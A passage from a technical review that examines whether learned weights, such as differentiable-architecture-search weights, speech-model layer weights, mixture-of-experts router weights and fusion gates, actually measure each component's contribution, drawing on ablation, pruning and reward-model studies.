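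In *Cyclic Differentiable Architecture Search*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2020) also described learned weights as a poor guide to how architectures rank in the final evaluation, but they kept the weights and changed the training. DARTS searches with a small network and then builds a larger one, so they trained the two together and used the larger one to guide the weights. Their error on CIFAR-10 in the DARTS search space was 2.48%, equal to Wang and colleagues' best run with standard DARTS, so choosing by removal is not the only remedy.

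Some recent papers still describe the architecture variables as measures of each operation's importance. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) calls them "indicators for each operator's contribution", and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) says that they define how important each operation is. Both describe a search that ends by keeping the operation with the largest weight.

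In *DASH*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same rule to reduce the computation needed to run a language model. For each layer of a 36-layer model, they chose among full attention, attention limited to nearby tokens, and a "linear" form that needs less computation. They froze the operations and trained only the weights, so an operation's output could not grow to offset a small weight. They also lowered the softmax temperature during the search, which pushed each layer's mixture towards the single operation that the final model would use. Both steps bring the weights closer to the final choice of one operation per layer.

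With the equivalent of about five layers of full attention, the resulting model scored 73.58 on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, compared with 70.75 for the best earlier selection method. The earlier scores come from another paper, and the comparison is between whole methods, so it does not isolate the effect of choosing the largest weight. The training loss also penalizes operations that take more compute, so full attention may get a small weight because of the compute it takes rather than because it is less useful.

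### Layer weights in language and speech models

Speech researchers took the weighted sum of layers from language-model research, where Peters and colleagues introduced it. They also adopted the habit of reading each layer's weight as its contribution, as *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* does.

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, tested whether the habit is justified. For each of the 15 speech tasks in their SUPERB benchmark, they froze a pretrained speech model, then trained one weight per layer together with a small network for the task. The weighted sum of the layers usually works better than the last layer alone. With HuBERT Base, for example, it raised speaker identification accuracy from 64.84% to 81.42%.

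Yang and colleagues found that in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer's features have tiny values compared with those of other layers, but its learned weight is extremely large. They inferred that the weights both even out differences in scale between layers and pick out the informative layers.

This may not be the full explanation, because the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 contains little useful information, so enlarging its term should not help. Softmax weights must sum to one, and weight on a layer with tiny features adds almost nothing to the weighted sum of layers. Training may therefore have put excess weight on the last layer, much as BERT puts large attention weights on separators with short vectors. Under either explanation, the largest weight is weak evidence of what the layer contributes.

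Yang and colleagues normalised each layer's features to remove the effect of scale, then retrained the weights. This did not affect performance on the tasks. They also trained a separate model on each odd-numbered layer alone, skipping the even-numbered layers to save computation. They then compared the layers' weights with the performance of these single-layer models using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

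| Task | Correlation between layer weight and single-layer performance |
|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | 0.393 |
| Speaker identification | 0.494 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.371 |
| Voice conversion | −0.693 |
| Speech enhancement | 0.711 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that layer weights are unreliable for interpreting a model and recommended testing each layer separately. But four of the five correlations are positive, so after normalisation the weights carry some information about which layers work well. That information is substantial for speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. It is weak for the first three tasks, where the weights account for only 14% to 24% of the variation in the performance ranking, based on the squared correlations. The p-values for these tasks are all below 0.05, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest because neighbouring layers are similar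 and therefore not independent observations. For speaker identification, the weights did not identify the best layer in either of the models that Yang and colleagues plotted.

In voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, the layers with larger weights tended to do worse when used alone. Yang and colleagues attribute this to layers rich in information about the speaker, which mislead the training and let the original speaker's voice leak into the converted speech. If so, the weights may correctly show which layers the network relies on, but relying on those layers makes the result worse.

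The best single layer also beat the weighted sum for every model tested on this task. With HuBERT Large, the distance between converted and real speech was 7.22 for the weighted sum and 7.06 for the best layer. A softmax can put almost all its weight on one layer, so the weighted sum could have nearly matched the best layer, but training did not produce those weights.

### Quality alone and contribution to a mixture

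Yang and colleagues' comparison tests whether a layer with a large weight works well alone. A layer that works well alone may still contribute little to the mixture if it repeats what another layer already supplies.

Suppose layers A, B and C all estimate the same quantity. A and B have an error variance of 1 and always make the same error, while C has an error variance of 4 and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The best mixture gives A and B a combined weight of 0.8 and C a weight of 0.2, for an error variance of 0.8. Removing either A or B and retraining the weights leaves the error variance at 0.8, because the other layer takes over the missing weight. Removing C raises it to 1, even though C is the least accurate layer on its own.

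If the gate divides the 0.8 equally between A and B, the three weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. This ranking matches the layers' quality but not their retraining effects. Even a correlation of 1 between weights and single-layer performance would therefore not have shown that the weights measure contribution. A low correlation does not rule it out either, because a layer that is weak alone may deserve a large weight for what it adds to the others.

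Layers in the same transformer overlap by design, because each block adds an update to the state it receives. Write $h_0$ for the starting state, $u_k$ for the update from block $k$, and $h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_\ell$ for the state after block $\ell$. With layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ that sum to one,

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_{\ell \ge k} \alpha_\ell \Big)\, u_k.$$

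Each block's update has a total weight in the sum equal to the weight of its own layer plus the weights of all later layers. In a model with three layers weighted 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the first block's update has a total weight of 1, the second 0.8 and the third 0.5. The last block's update therefore has the smallest total weight, even though the last layer has the largest weight.

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) uses a weighted sum of this form, without normalising the layers, to predict from a language model's internal states whether its answer to a question is correct. They trained the predictor in one language, French in their main experiments, and tested it on others. They concluded from the learned weights and several ablations that the relevant information is concentrated in the middle layers. The weights alone would support only the narrower claim that this information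 is present by the middle layers. An earlier block may have computed it, because a sum with nearly all its weight on a middle layer includes the updates from every block up to that layer at almost full weight.

### Recent practice in speech research

Many speech researchers still treat layer weights as measures of importance, though some add corrections or warnings. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) wrote that analysing the weights identifies how much each block contributes to a task. For one kind of model, they had to insert a learned matrix after each block, so they multiplied each weight by the size of its matrix. This corrects part of the scale problem but leaves out differences in the size of the features themselves. They did not correct the weights for WavLM Large, one of the models with a tiny last layer.

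*VARAN* interprets WavLM's layer weights as showing each layer's importance. In the same paragraph, it cites a finding that layer weights are not correlated with the layers' performance, which doesn't fit well with that interpretation. As cited, the finding is also stronger than Yang and colleagues' results.

*Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) reports that a model trained to reconstruct clean sound puts a heavy weight on layer 0, the input to the transformer, and interprets this as the model prioritising acoustic detail. This interpretation is more defensible than most, because Yang and colleagues found their highest correlation on speech enhancement, where the lower layers also performed best alone. The 2026 paper then sets the weights by how much information each layer carries about speech sounds, and these weights are larger for the upper layers.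 This suggests that layer weights depend heavily on the objective, so a large weight for one purpose shouldn't be taken as a general measure of a layer's value.

The weights can also change when the objective stays the same. *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R* (2026) plots the layer weights of two detectors over several training runs. In one detector, the layers with large weights differed from run to run. In the other, which finds a separate decision boundary for each layer before combining them, layers 4 to 8 and 18 to 21 more consistently had large weights. This consistency makes the weights easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that those layers detect fakes better than the others.

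*INSPIRE* (2026) measures how well individual layers of HuBERT Large and WavLM Large retrieve recordings that match an instruction, without relying on learned layer weights. On a dataset that tests speaker characteristics, performance peaks in the lower to middle layers and then declines. This supports the claim about speaker information in early and middle layers, at least for retrieval.

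## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Researchers can test one layer of a speech model by training a small network on that layer alone. This is harder with an expert in a language model, because the expert processes only some of the tokens and usually runs alongside other experts. The direct test is ablation, which means removing the expert and measuring how the model's predictions change. Many papers that describe experts' contributions report router weights but no ablations.

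### Router weights reported as contributions

*Evaluating Expert Contributions in a MoE LLM for Quiz-Based Tasks* (Chernov, 2025) studied OLMoE, a language model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. For each token, the router selects eight experts per layer. The model answered the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU benchmark. Chernov recorded the router weights at the point where the model predicts the answer letter and treated them as the experts' contributions.

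Across all the questions, the router selected only 271 of the 1,024 experts at the last position, based on the sum of the published counts for each layer. Chernov concluded that the others could be deleted for quiz tasks without any loss. But the model also uses the states it computed for the words of the question, and other experts may have helped compute those. If every prompt ends with the same words, that alone could explain why the router selected so few experts at the last position.

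The eight selected weights were close to uniform by entropy, which averaged 1.85 to 2.05 depending on the layer, out of a possible 2.08. But weights with entropy this high can still differ widely. In the first layer, where entropy averaged 1.85, one expert had an average weight of 32% and several others had about 5%.

Chernov also calculated each expert's accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions for which the router selected it. In the last layer, these accuracies ranged from 45% to 80%, while the whole model scored 52.5%. Chernov suggested increasing the weights of the accurate experts. However, the answers come from the whole model, so an expert that the router selects for easy questions gets a high accuracy even if it adds nothing useful.

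*MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) presents software that combines existing language models into one mixture-of-experts model and displays how each token is routed. The software averages each expert's router weight over the layers, and Chamma and colleagues call this average the expert's aggregated contribution. The display helps users notice when a router sends nearly everything to one expert. A further problem with using the average to measure contribution is that it counts all layers equally, although removing an expert can affect predictions much more in some layers than in others.

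### An audit of three language models

Engmann and colleagues tested whether the statistics engineers use to choose which experts to remove predict how much harm each removal does. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE (which selects 4 of 60 experts for each token) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64). The last two also have shared experts that run on every token, and the researchers left those in place.

Engmann and colleagues calculated four statistics for each expert over a body of text: how often the router selects it, the size of its output, its average router weight when selected, and the standard deviation of its output. For each statistic, they tested five layers per model, with 200 token positions per layer. At each position they followed these steps:

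1. Rank the selected experts by the statistic.
2. Replace the output of the highest-ranked expert with zero and record the change in loss.
3. Restore that expert and do the same with the lowest-ranked one.
4. Subtract the second change from the first.

If the statistic is a valid guide, the result should be positive on average. Engmann and colleagues measured the effect by Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With 20 tests per model, they required a p-value below 0.0025 on a t-test and a consistent result on a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 tests met both requirements.

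As a control, they ranked the experts by their router weights for the token in question instead of by an average over the text. They ran 15 more tests this way, with a threshold of 0.01. Only OLMoE's last layer passed the t-test, with $d = 0.231$ (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37, $p = 0.0013$). If the differences were normally distributed, removing the expert with the largest weight would have done more harm than removing the one with the smallest weight at about 59% of positions. Even in this layer, then, the router weights only weakly predict which removal does more harm for an individual token.

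This result differs less from the 60 failures than Engmann and colleagues suggest. In Qwen's last layer, the standard deviation of the output had an effect of 0.222 and a t-test p-value of 0.002, but they rejected that result because the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. For the router weight in OLMoE's last layer, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, which also misses the test's threshold of 0.01, so the same rule would reject this result too.

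The 60 failures also don't show that every effect is zero, as Engmann and colleagues acknowledge. Each 95% interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. With 200 positions and a significance threshold of 0.0025, a test would detect a true effect of 0.1 only about one time in twenty. The table below gives the pooled published effects for each way of ranking the experts.

| Ranking of the selected experts | Positive effects out of 15 | Average $d$ | Largest $d$ |
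|---|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects the expert | 10 | 0.03 | 0.163 |
| Size of output | 14 | 0.06 | 0.157 |
| Average router weight when selected | 8 | 0.01 | 0.129 |
| Standard deviation of output | 12 | 0.06 | 0.222 |
| Router weight for this token | 13 | 0.08 | 0.231 |

If output size had no effect and the tests were independent, 14 or more positive results out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The result is only suggestive, because the tests may share token positions and the comparison was not planned in advance. Still, output size and the token's own router weight probably help a little in predicting the harm from removing an expert, but there is no sign that the average router weight does.

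Engmann and colleagues also measured how far each removal moved the layer's sum. This distance equals the length of the expert's weighted term, $g_i \lVert f_i \rVert$. In Qwen, the rank correlation between router weight and this distance was between 0.56 and 0.74 in every layer tested. Some correlation is expected because the weight is part of the formula. The correlation between the distance and the removal's effect on the model's output scores was much lower, at 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others. In OLMoE, this second correlation became strong only in the last layer. Router weights therefore indicate the size of an expert's weighted term fairly well, but that size is a poor guide to the term's effect on the prediction.

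### Removing seven of eight experts

In a second experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed between one and seven of the eight selected experts in a single layer, starting with the expert that had the largest router weight. They tested six layers, using 500 token positions for each. Removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) in the early and middle layers, compared with 0.431 in the last layer. These increases correspond to multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.92 and 0.65. Removing just one expert in the last layer raised the loss as much as removing seven in the tenth layer.

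The average conceals large differences between tokens. Even in the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at the median position. But at one position in twenty, it raised the loss by at least 2.63 nats, enough to divide the probability of the correct token by about 14.

Engmann and colleagues concluded that pruning, the permanent deletion of experts, succeeds in such models because deleting almost any expert in the early layers does little harm. Their workshop paper is limited in scope. Each test of a statistic removed one expert at one position, whereas pruning removes many experts for every token. All three models also select at least four experts per token, so the results may not apply to models with less redundancy, such as Mixtral, which selects two of eight.

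### Pruning by output size

Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, compared 16 criteria for choosing which experts to delete from Mixtral. The best criterion was activation norm, the total size of an expert's outputs over a sample of text, with the lowest-scoring experts deleted. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The intact model's perplexity was 7.44.

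The table compares this criterion with random deletion under three procedures. The first deletes all the selected experts at once. The second deletes one expert per layer, measures the norms again and repeats. The third also trains the model briefly after each round.

| Experts deleted | Random, at once | Lowest norm, at once | Random, in rounds | Lowest norm, in rounds | Random, rounds with training | Lowest norm, rounds with training |
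|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 11.25 | 7.95 | 7.94 | 7.90 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| 25% | 12.74 | 8.56 | 10.98 | 8.53 | 11.01 | 8.38 |
| 50% | 17.08 | 14.74 | 15.85 | 10.44 | 14.13 | 9.76 |
| 75% | 36.92 | 30.59 | 32.73 | 17.39 | 27.33 | 13.05 |

In Mixtral, the criterion for choosing which experts to remove matters. When half the experts are removed without further training, perplexity is 10.44 with the lowest-norm rule applied in rounds, compared with 15.85 with random removal.

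The first row also shows how much the results of random deletion depend on chance. Deleting 12.5% takes only one round, so "at once" and "in rounds" should be the same procedure, yet random deletion gave 11.25 in one case and 7.94 in the other. Jaiswal and colleagues found that most single experts could be removed from Mixtral with little effect, while a few caused an abrupt rise in perplexity. Much of a criterion's advantage may therefore come from avoiding those few experts.

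The 16 criteria don't include the average gate weight. The closest are how often the router selects an expert and the length of the parameter vector with which the router scores an expert. Selection frequency did worse than the activation norm. With vector length, Jaiswal and colleagues got good results by deleting the experts with the longest vectors, which worked better than deleting those with the shortest, although one might expect a long vector to mark an expert that the router favours strongly.

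### Gate weight multiplied by output size

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a criterion that uses both factors of the weighted term. The score of expert $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\, \lVert f_j(x) \rVert,$$

where $X_j$ is the set of tokens for which the router selects expert $j$. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores.

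The derivation starts from what the router does after the deletion. For a token that would have used expert $j$, it selects the next expert $i$, with a weight $g_i'$ no larger than $g_j$. Apart from a rescaling of the other experts, the layer's sum changes by $g_j f_j - g_i' f_i$, and the length of this change is at most

$$g_j \left( \lVert f_j \rVert + \lVert f_i \rVert \right).$$

The score keeps the first part of this bound and leaves out the second, which depends on the replacement.

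REAP can rank experts differently from the other criteria that *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) describes. Suppose the router sends expert A 20 of every 100 tokens, with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of length 1. It sends expert B 2 of every 100, with a gate weight of 0.3 and an output of length 3.

| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | Expert deleted |
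|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency: number of tokens | 20 | 2 | B |
| Activation norm: sum of output lengths | 20 | 6 | B |
| Mean activation norm: average output length | 1 | 3 | A |
| REAP: average weight times length | 0.1 | 0.9 | A |

REAP keeps an expert that the router rarely selects if it adds a large term to the layer's output when it runs. Lasby and colleagues tested models with 20 billion to a trillion parameters and found that REAP outperformed other pruning methods on tasks where the model writes an answer, especially when half the experts were removed. Two of the largest models lost at most 2% accuracy at writing code after losing half their experts.

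This is good evidence for the product of weight and output size, but not for the weight alone. Lasby and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Muzio and colleagues in which gate values worked better than selection frequency. But one method in that comparison ranked experts across the whole model and the other ranked them within each layer, so the gate values may not account for all of the improvement.

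Even the product of gate weight and output length leaves out the output's direction. *RAZOR* (2026) points out that gate weights and output lengths together can't in general determine which deletion changes a layer's sum least. Suppose three experts have equal weights and the outputs $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each of length 1. Their weighted sum is $(0.73, 0)$. If the remaining weights are rescaled to one half each, deleting the first expert moves the sum to $(0.6, 0)$, a distance of 0.13. Deleting the second moves it to $(0.8, -0.4)$, a distance of 0.41. All three experts have the same REAP score on this input, but deleting the second changes the sum about three times as much as deleting the first.

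*FN-Prune* (2026) similarly criticises such scores for measuring each expert in isolation. It proposes measuring how deleting an expert changes the input to the next part of the network, after that input has been combined with the output of earlier layers and normalised. It also cites earlier work in which selection frequency predicted the damage well enough when engineers kept a moderate share of the experts.

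*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) is more favourable to router statistics. It uses them as weights in its own two pruning methods and calls selection frequency and mean router score "effective priors of expert importance". Multiplying all the router's signals together worked best, but the paper uses frequency alone by default because it is simpler. These methods also use other measurements of the experts, so the result shows that router statistics help but not that they are enough alone.

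### Why pruning can work without a valid measure for each token

The total harm from deleting an expert depends on how many tokens use it and on the harm at each of those tokens. Separating the total harm from the harm at a single token makes it easier to reconcile the audit with the pruning results.

Suppose the router selects expert A for 20% of tokens and expert B for 2%, and that removing either raises the loss by 0.05 nats at every token that uses it. Removing A raises the average loss over all tokens by 0.01 nats, and removing B raises it by 0.001. An engineer who removed the less frequently selected expert would correctly choose B. But at a token that uses both experts, removing A does as much harm as removing B. The audit compares only experts selected for the same token, so it would show no relationship between how often an expert is selected and how much harm its removal does.

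Frequency can therefore be a good criterion for pruning even though it failed the audit. This reasoning doesn't apply to an expert's average router weight when selected, because that average excludes the tokens that don't use the expert. It could still help with pruning if the router also tends to select experts with large average weights often.

Pruning also substitutes another expert for the one removed, while the audit leaves its place empty. The substitution can reduce the harm, but it also changes routing elsewhere. *TENP* (2026) compared selection counts in a DeepSeek model before and after pruning. Some remaining experts received more tokens and others fewer, with larger changes in the deeper layers. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) found that the effect of replacing an expert can be predicted more accurately by accounting for later layers selecting different experts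 in response.

A score measured before pruning can be out of date once the first experts are gone. This would explain why Jaiswal and colleagues got much better results by measuring the norms again after each round. With half of Mixtral's experts deleted, remeasuring reduced the perplexity from 14.74 to 10.44 without any training. Training then reduced it to 9.76, but that last figure is closer to a measure of retraining than of removing experts from a finished model.

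### Larger effects in other removal experiments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, found much larger effects when they restricted the number of experts, apparently in every layer at once. They tested recall of facts such as capital cities by counting how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens. OLMoE scored 0.83 with all eight selected experts and 0.81 with three, but no more than 0.19 with one. Engmann and colleagues had found that leaving one expert in a single early or middle layer did little harm, so a model can apparently tolerate this reduction in one such layer but not in every layer at once.

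Li and colleagues' results for Qwen1.5-MoE are the best evidence here in favour of router weights.

| Experts kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Shared and all four selected | 0.85 |
| Shared and the one with the largest weight | 0.82 |
| Shared and the one with the second-largest weight | 0.04 |
| Shared only | 0.03 |

The expert with the largest weight was nearly sufficient by itself, but the second was nearly useless alone. If the experiment kept the original weights, the second expert's smaller weight could explain part of this difference. The audit found no comparable difference in Qwen, but it removed only one expert at a time, so the others could still supply the missing information.

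Li and colleagues also blocked up to ten experts that contained many of the neurons most important for a type of fact. They scored each neuron by how much its output, multiplied by the gate weight, raised the probability of the answer. They measured performance using mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second.

For capital cities, blocking ten experts lowered this score from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen and from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE. The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, but the table shows a fall to 0.76, which is a loss of 24%. OLMoE was therefore more robust than Qwen on this task, contrary to the paper's main conclusion, although it lost more on the other four tasks in the table. Because these results are compared with the intact model and not with blocking ten other experts, they don't show how well the scores identify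 the experts that matter.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports large effects from removing a single expert. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing the expert with the largest weight in one layer reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. The experiment removed the expert for every token in the prompt by setting its parameters to zero. It shows that an expert with a large weight can matter, but it doesn't compare that expert with one with a small weight.

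*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) does include a matched comparison, and its result is closer to the audit's. It removed one expert that the router had selected for prompts about religion or clock times and, separately, a control expert. On 42 religion prompts where the two experts' outputs had similar sizes, removing the selected expert lowered the probability of religion words by only 0.09 percentage points more than removing the control did (95% interval: 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less). The paper suggests that the model may compensate for one missing expert. The clock-time test could show little because the probability of a suitable word was already 99.98%.

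### Contribution contrast in reward models

The effect of an expert is easier to calculate when its output is a single number that feeds directly into the decision. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models of this kind, each with 20 experts. The router takes a prompt $x$ and gives expert $k$ a weight $\pi_k(x)$. The expert gives each response $y$ a score $r_k(x, y)$, and the response's reward is the weighted sum of its scores. The model chooses the response with the higher reward.

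The router never sees the responses, so an expert has the same weight for both and can influence the choice only by scoring them differently, like the safety score in the first section. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the difference between the scores of the two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\left[ r_k(x, y_1) - r_k(x, y_2) \right].$$

The sign of $\Delta c_k$ shows which response the expert favours, and its absolute value is called the expert's contribution contrast. The $\Delta c_k$ of all the experts add up to the difference between the two rewards.

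For example, suppose three experts have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and score differences of 0.2, 2 and −1. Their signed contributions are 0.14, 0.40 and −0.10, which add up to 0.44, so the model scores the first response higher. The second expert contributes most, even though its weight is less than a third of the first expert's.

To find example pairs that show what each expert does, Wang and colleagues ranked the pairs separately by the expert's router weight, the absolute difference between its scores, and contribution contrast. For the highest-ranked pairs, using cut-offs from 1% to 10%, they measured how often the expert preferred the same response as the full model and how often removing the expert reversed the model's preference. The table gives the results for one set of models, trained on preferences from Reddit.

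| Ranking of the pairs | Expert agrees with model | Removal reverses preference |
|---|---|---|
| Router weight | 77.86% | 8.29% |
| Score difference | 85.59% | 7.51% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.44% | 7.94% |

Contribution contrast gave the highest agreement. This is partly due to how it is defined, because it ranks a pair highly when the expert's term is large, and a large term tends to determine the sign of the sum. In the removal test, the pairs with the largest router weights did slightly better, although the differences are small and may be due to chance.

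A large contrast need not mean a reversal. In the example, removing the second expert leaves $0.14 - 0.10 = 0.04$, so the model still prefers the first response, even though that expert supplied most of the difference. If the third expert's score difference were −2 instead of −1, the remainder would be −0.06 and the preference would reverse. Removal reverses a preference only when the remaining experts' combined scores favour the other response. Rescaling their weights wouldn't change this.

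Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in further models, which they trained with penalties designed to make the router weights, rather than the contrasts, sparse and distinct. In those models, removal reversed 1.28% of the preferences on pairs ranked by router weight and 0.16% on pairs ranked by contrast. Contribution contrast measures how much an expert adds to a preference, but finding out whether the preference depends on that expert requires a separate calculation.

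How the models were trained also affected the removal results more than the choice of ranking did. On pairs ranked by contrast, 7.94% of preferences reversed in the models with penalties on the contrasts, about 50 times the 0.16% in the models with penalties on the router weights. Comparing a method based on router weights in one model with a method based on contrasts in another would therefore be a poor test of the two measures.

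### Why the router selects an expert

Researchers can also try to explain the router weights themselves. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) presents a method for describing in words when the router selects an expert. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The method finds the features that most affect whether the router selects an expert, collects passages where those features are active, and has a language model summarise the passages.

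Lasy and colleagues tested each description by having a second language model use it to predict whether the router would select the expert in new passages. The average F1 score was 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 when the description was replaced by a list of the tokens most often routed to the expert. Always predicting selection would score 0.26, so the descriptions are informative but far from complete.

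They also found that experts rarely have a single subject. For each expert in one late layer of each model, they took the 20 most predictive features and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 if assigned at random. One expert, for example, receives both C/C++ preprocessor directives and text about spices and herbs. A label such as "the programming expert", based on the few passages with the largest router weights, could miss most of what the expert receives.

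Lasy and colleagues compared their method with one that describes each expert from the passages where its gate weight times output size is largest. That method scored 0.38 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 for OLMoE. But the test measures how well a description predicts when the router selects an expert, while those passages show where the expert adds most to the layer's sum. A description could be right about the expert's largest effects and still fail to predict most of the times it runs.

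Accurately predicting which expert a router will select for a token does not show what the expert does with that token. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether a router groups tokens because their content is similar or because they need similar processing. An expert that receives both preprocessor directives and spices might apply the same operation to both or a different one to each. Finding out which requires examining the expert's outputs and the effects of changing them.

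## Removing branches from fusion networks

Unlike experts, the branches of a fusion network usually have separate inputs, so removing one tests whether the network needs a whole type of data, such as sound or images. Some networks predict just as well without the branch, even though it could have learned the task by itself. The usual explanation is that another branch learned faster and left it little to learn from.

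### How one branch can hold back another

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, derived this effect for networks that classify videos from sound and images. Their basic network concatenates the features of the two branches, $\varphi^a$ for audio and $\varphi^v$ for vision, and applies one linear layer. The layer's matrix splits into a block for each branch, so the logits are

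$$f = W^a \varphi^a + W^v \varphi^v + b.$$

This is a sum of two terms without gate weights. Both branches learn from the same gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For class $c$, this gradient is $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the correct class and $p_c$ otherwise, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$.

If there are two classes and neither branch has learned anything, the correct class has a probability of 0.5, so the gradient for its logit is −0.5. If the image branch then learns to put the correct logit 4 above the other, the probability rises to 0.982 and the gradient shrinks to −0.018. The sound branch then receives a training signal about 1/28 as strong as before, although it has still learned nothing.

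The image branch's training signal shrinks by the same factor, but that branch has already learned. The signal stays strong for examples the image branch gets wrong, so the sound branch can still learn from those. A branch is most at risk of learning little when its information largely repeats what a faster branch has already picked up.

A gate can widen the gap between branches that learn at different speeds. In a weighted sum, the gradient that reaches component $i$ is $g_i$ times the gradient at $y$, so a branch with a weight of 0.1 receives a ninth of the gradient that a branch with a weight of 0.9 receives. If the gate gives more weight to the branch that learns first, the slower one falls further behind, much like the experts that received little weight from Shazeer and colleagues' router. A small gate weight may therefore contribute to a branch's poor performance.

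Peng and colleagues checked for undertrained branches on VGGSound, a collection of videos in 309 classes of sound. The joint network classified the videos better than networks with only one input. But when they froze each of its branches and trained a new classifier on the branch's features, both branches did worse than branches trained alone, especially the image branch. They correct this by shrinking the leading branch's gradient. They estimate the ratio $\rho$ of the probabilities that the two branches give to the correct classes, and multiply the leading branch's gradient by $1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a ratio of 2, this leaves 24% of the gradient. A later version by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, also drops the leading branch's features at random during training.

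Which branch learns can also depend on the random starting weights. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved this for a simplified network that adds the outputs of two one-layer branches, one for each modality (type of input). For each class, one branch learns the features of that class while the other's weights barely change, which they call modality competition.

This happens because, early in training, a branch's response to a feature grows at a rate proportional to the response raised to a power of at least 2. Suppose the rate equals the response squared, and two branches start at 0.010 and 0.008. When the first reaches 1, the second is at 0.038. The loss then falls, and the second branch stays behind. A modality with a stronger signal is more likely to get ahead, but even a modality with a much weaker signal has some chance.

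Huang and colleagues assumed that in a small share $\mu_r$ of examples, modality $r$ lacks the information needed to identify the class. A network trained on that modality alone has a test error of about $\mu_r$. The joint network's error is about $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $p_r$ is the chance that modality $r$ wins. If $\mu_1$ is 2%, $\mu_2$ is 10%, $p_1$ is 70% and $p_2$ is 30%, the joint network's error is about 4.4%, more than twice the error of the better modality alone.

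The theorem is weaker in one respect than the paper suggests. With $K$ classes, a losing branch by itself has a test error of at least $1/K$, which the paper describes as almost random guessing. Random guessing would give an error of $1 - 1/K$. A branch that got one class entirely wrong and all the others right would have an error of $1/K$.

### Conditional utilisation

The two branches may also rely on each other to very different degrees. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) measures this in networks where each branch makes its own prediction and the final output is the average. Fusion modules connect the branches at several layers. Each module uses both branches' features to compute a sigmoid weight for every channel (one feature map in a layer). Wu and colleagues cut a branch off from the other input by replacing the other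 branch's features with their training-set averages before the module computed the weights.

They defined the conditional utilisation rate of input $m_1$ given input $m_0$ as

$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A_0 - A_0'}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy of the branch for $m_0$ when it can draw on both inputs, and $A_0'$ is its accuracy without $m_1$.

One network recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth video, which records distances from the camera. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth video (a rate of 0.63 for depth given colour), while the depth branch lost only 1% without information from the colour video (a rate of 0.01 for colour given depth). Wu and colleagues concluded that the network made almost no use of colour.

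Depth information reaches the colour branch only through the weights on the colour channels. These gate weights carry information about the answer, as in the earlier example where both components had constant outputs. A large weight on a colour channel would not be evidence that the network relies on colour, because the depth video may have determined that weight.

Wu and colleagues proposed the "greedy learner hypothesis", that a jointly trained network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest. They trained 60 gesture networks with various learning rates and starting values. The two utilization rates differed by about 0.4 on average, in favour of the same input. When both branches received copies of one input, the difference averaged about zero, so the design did not favour either branch.

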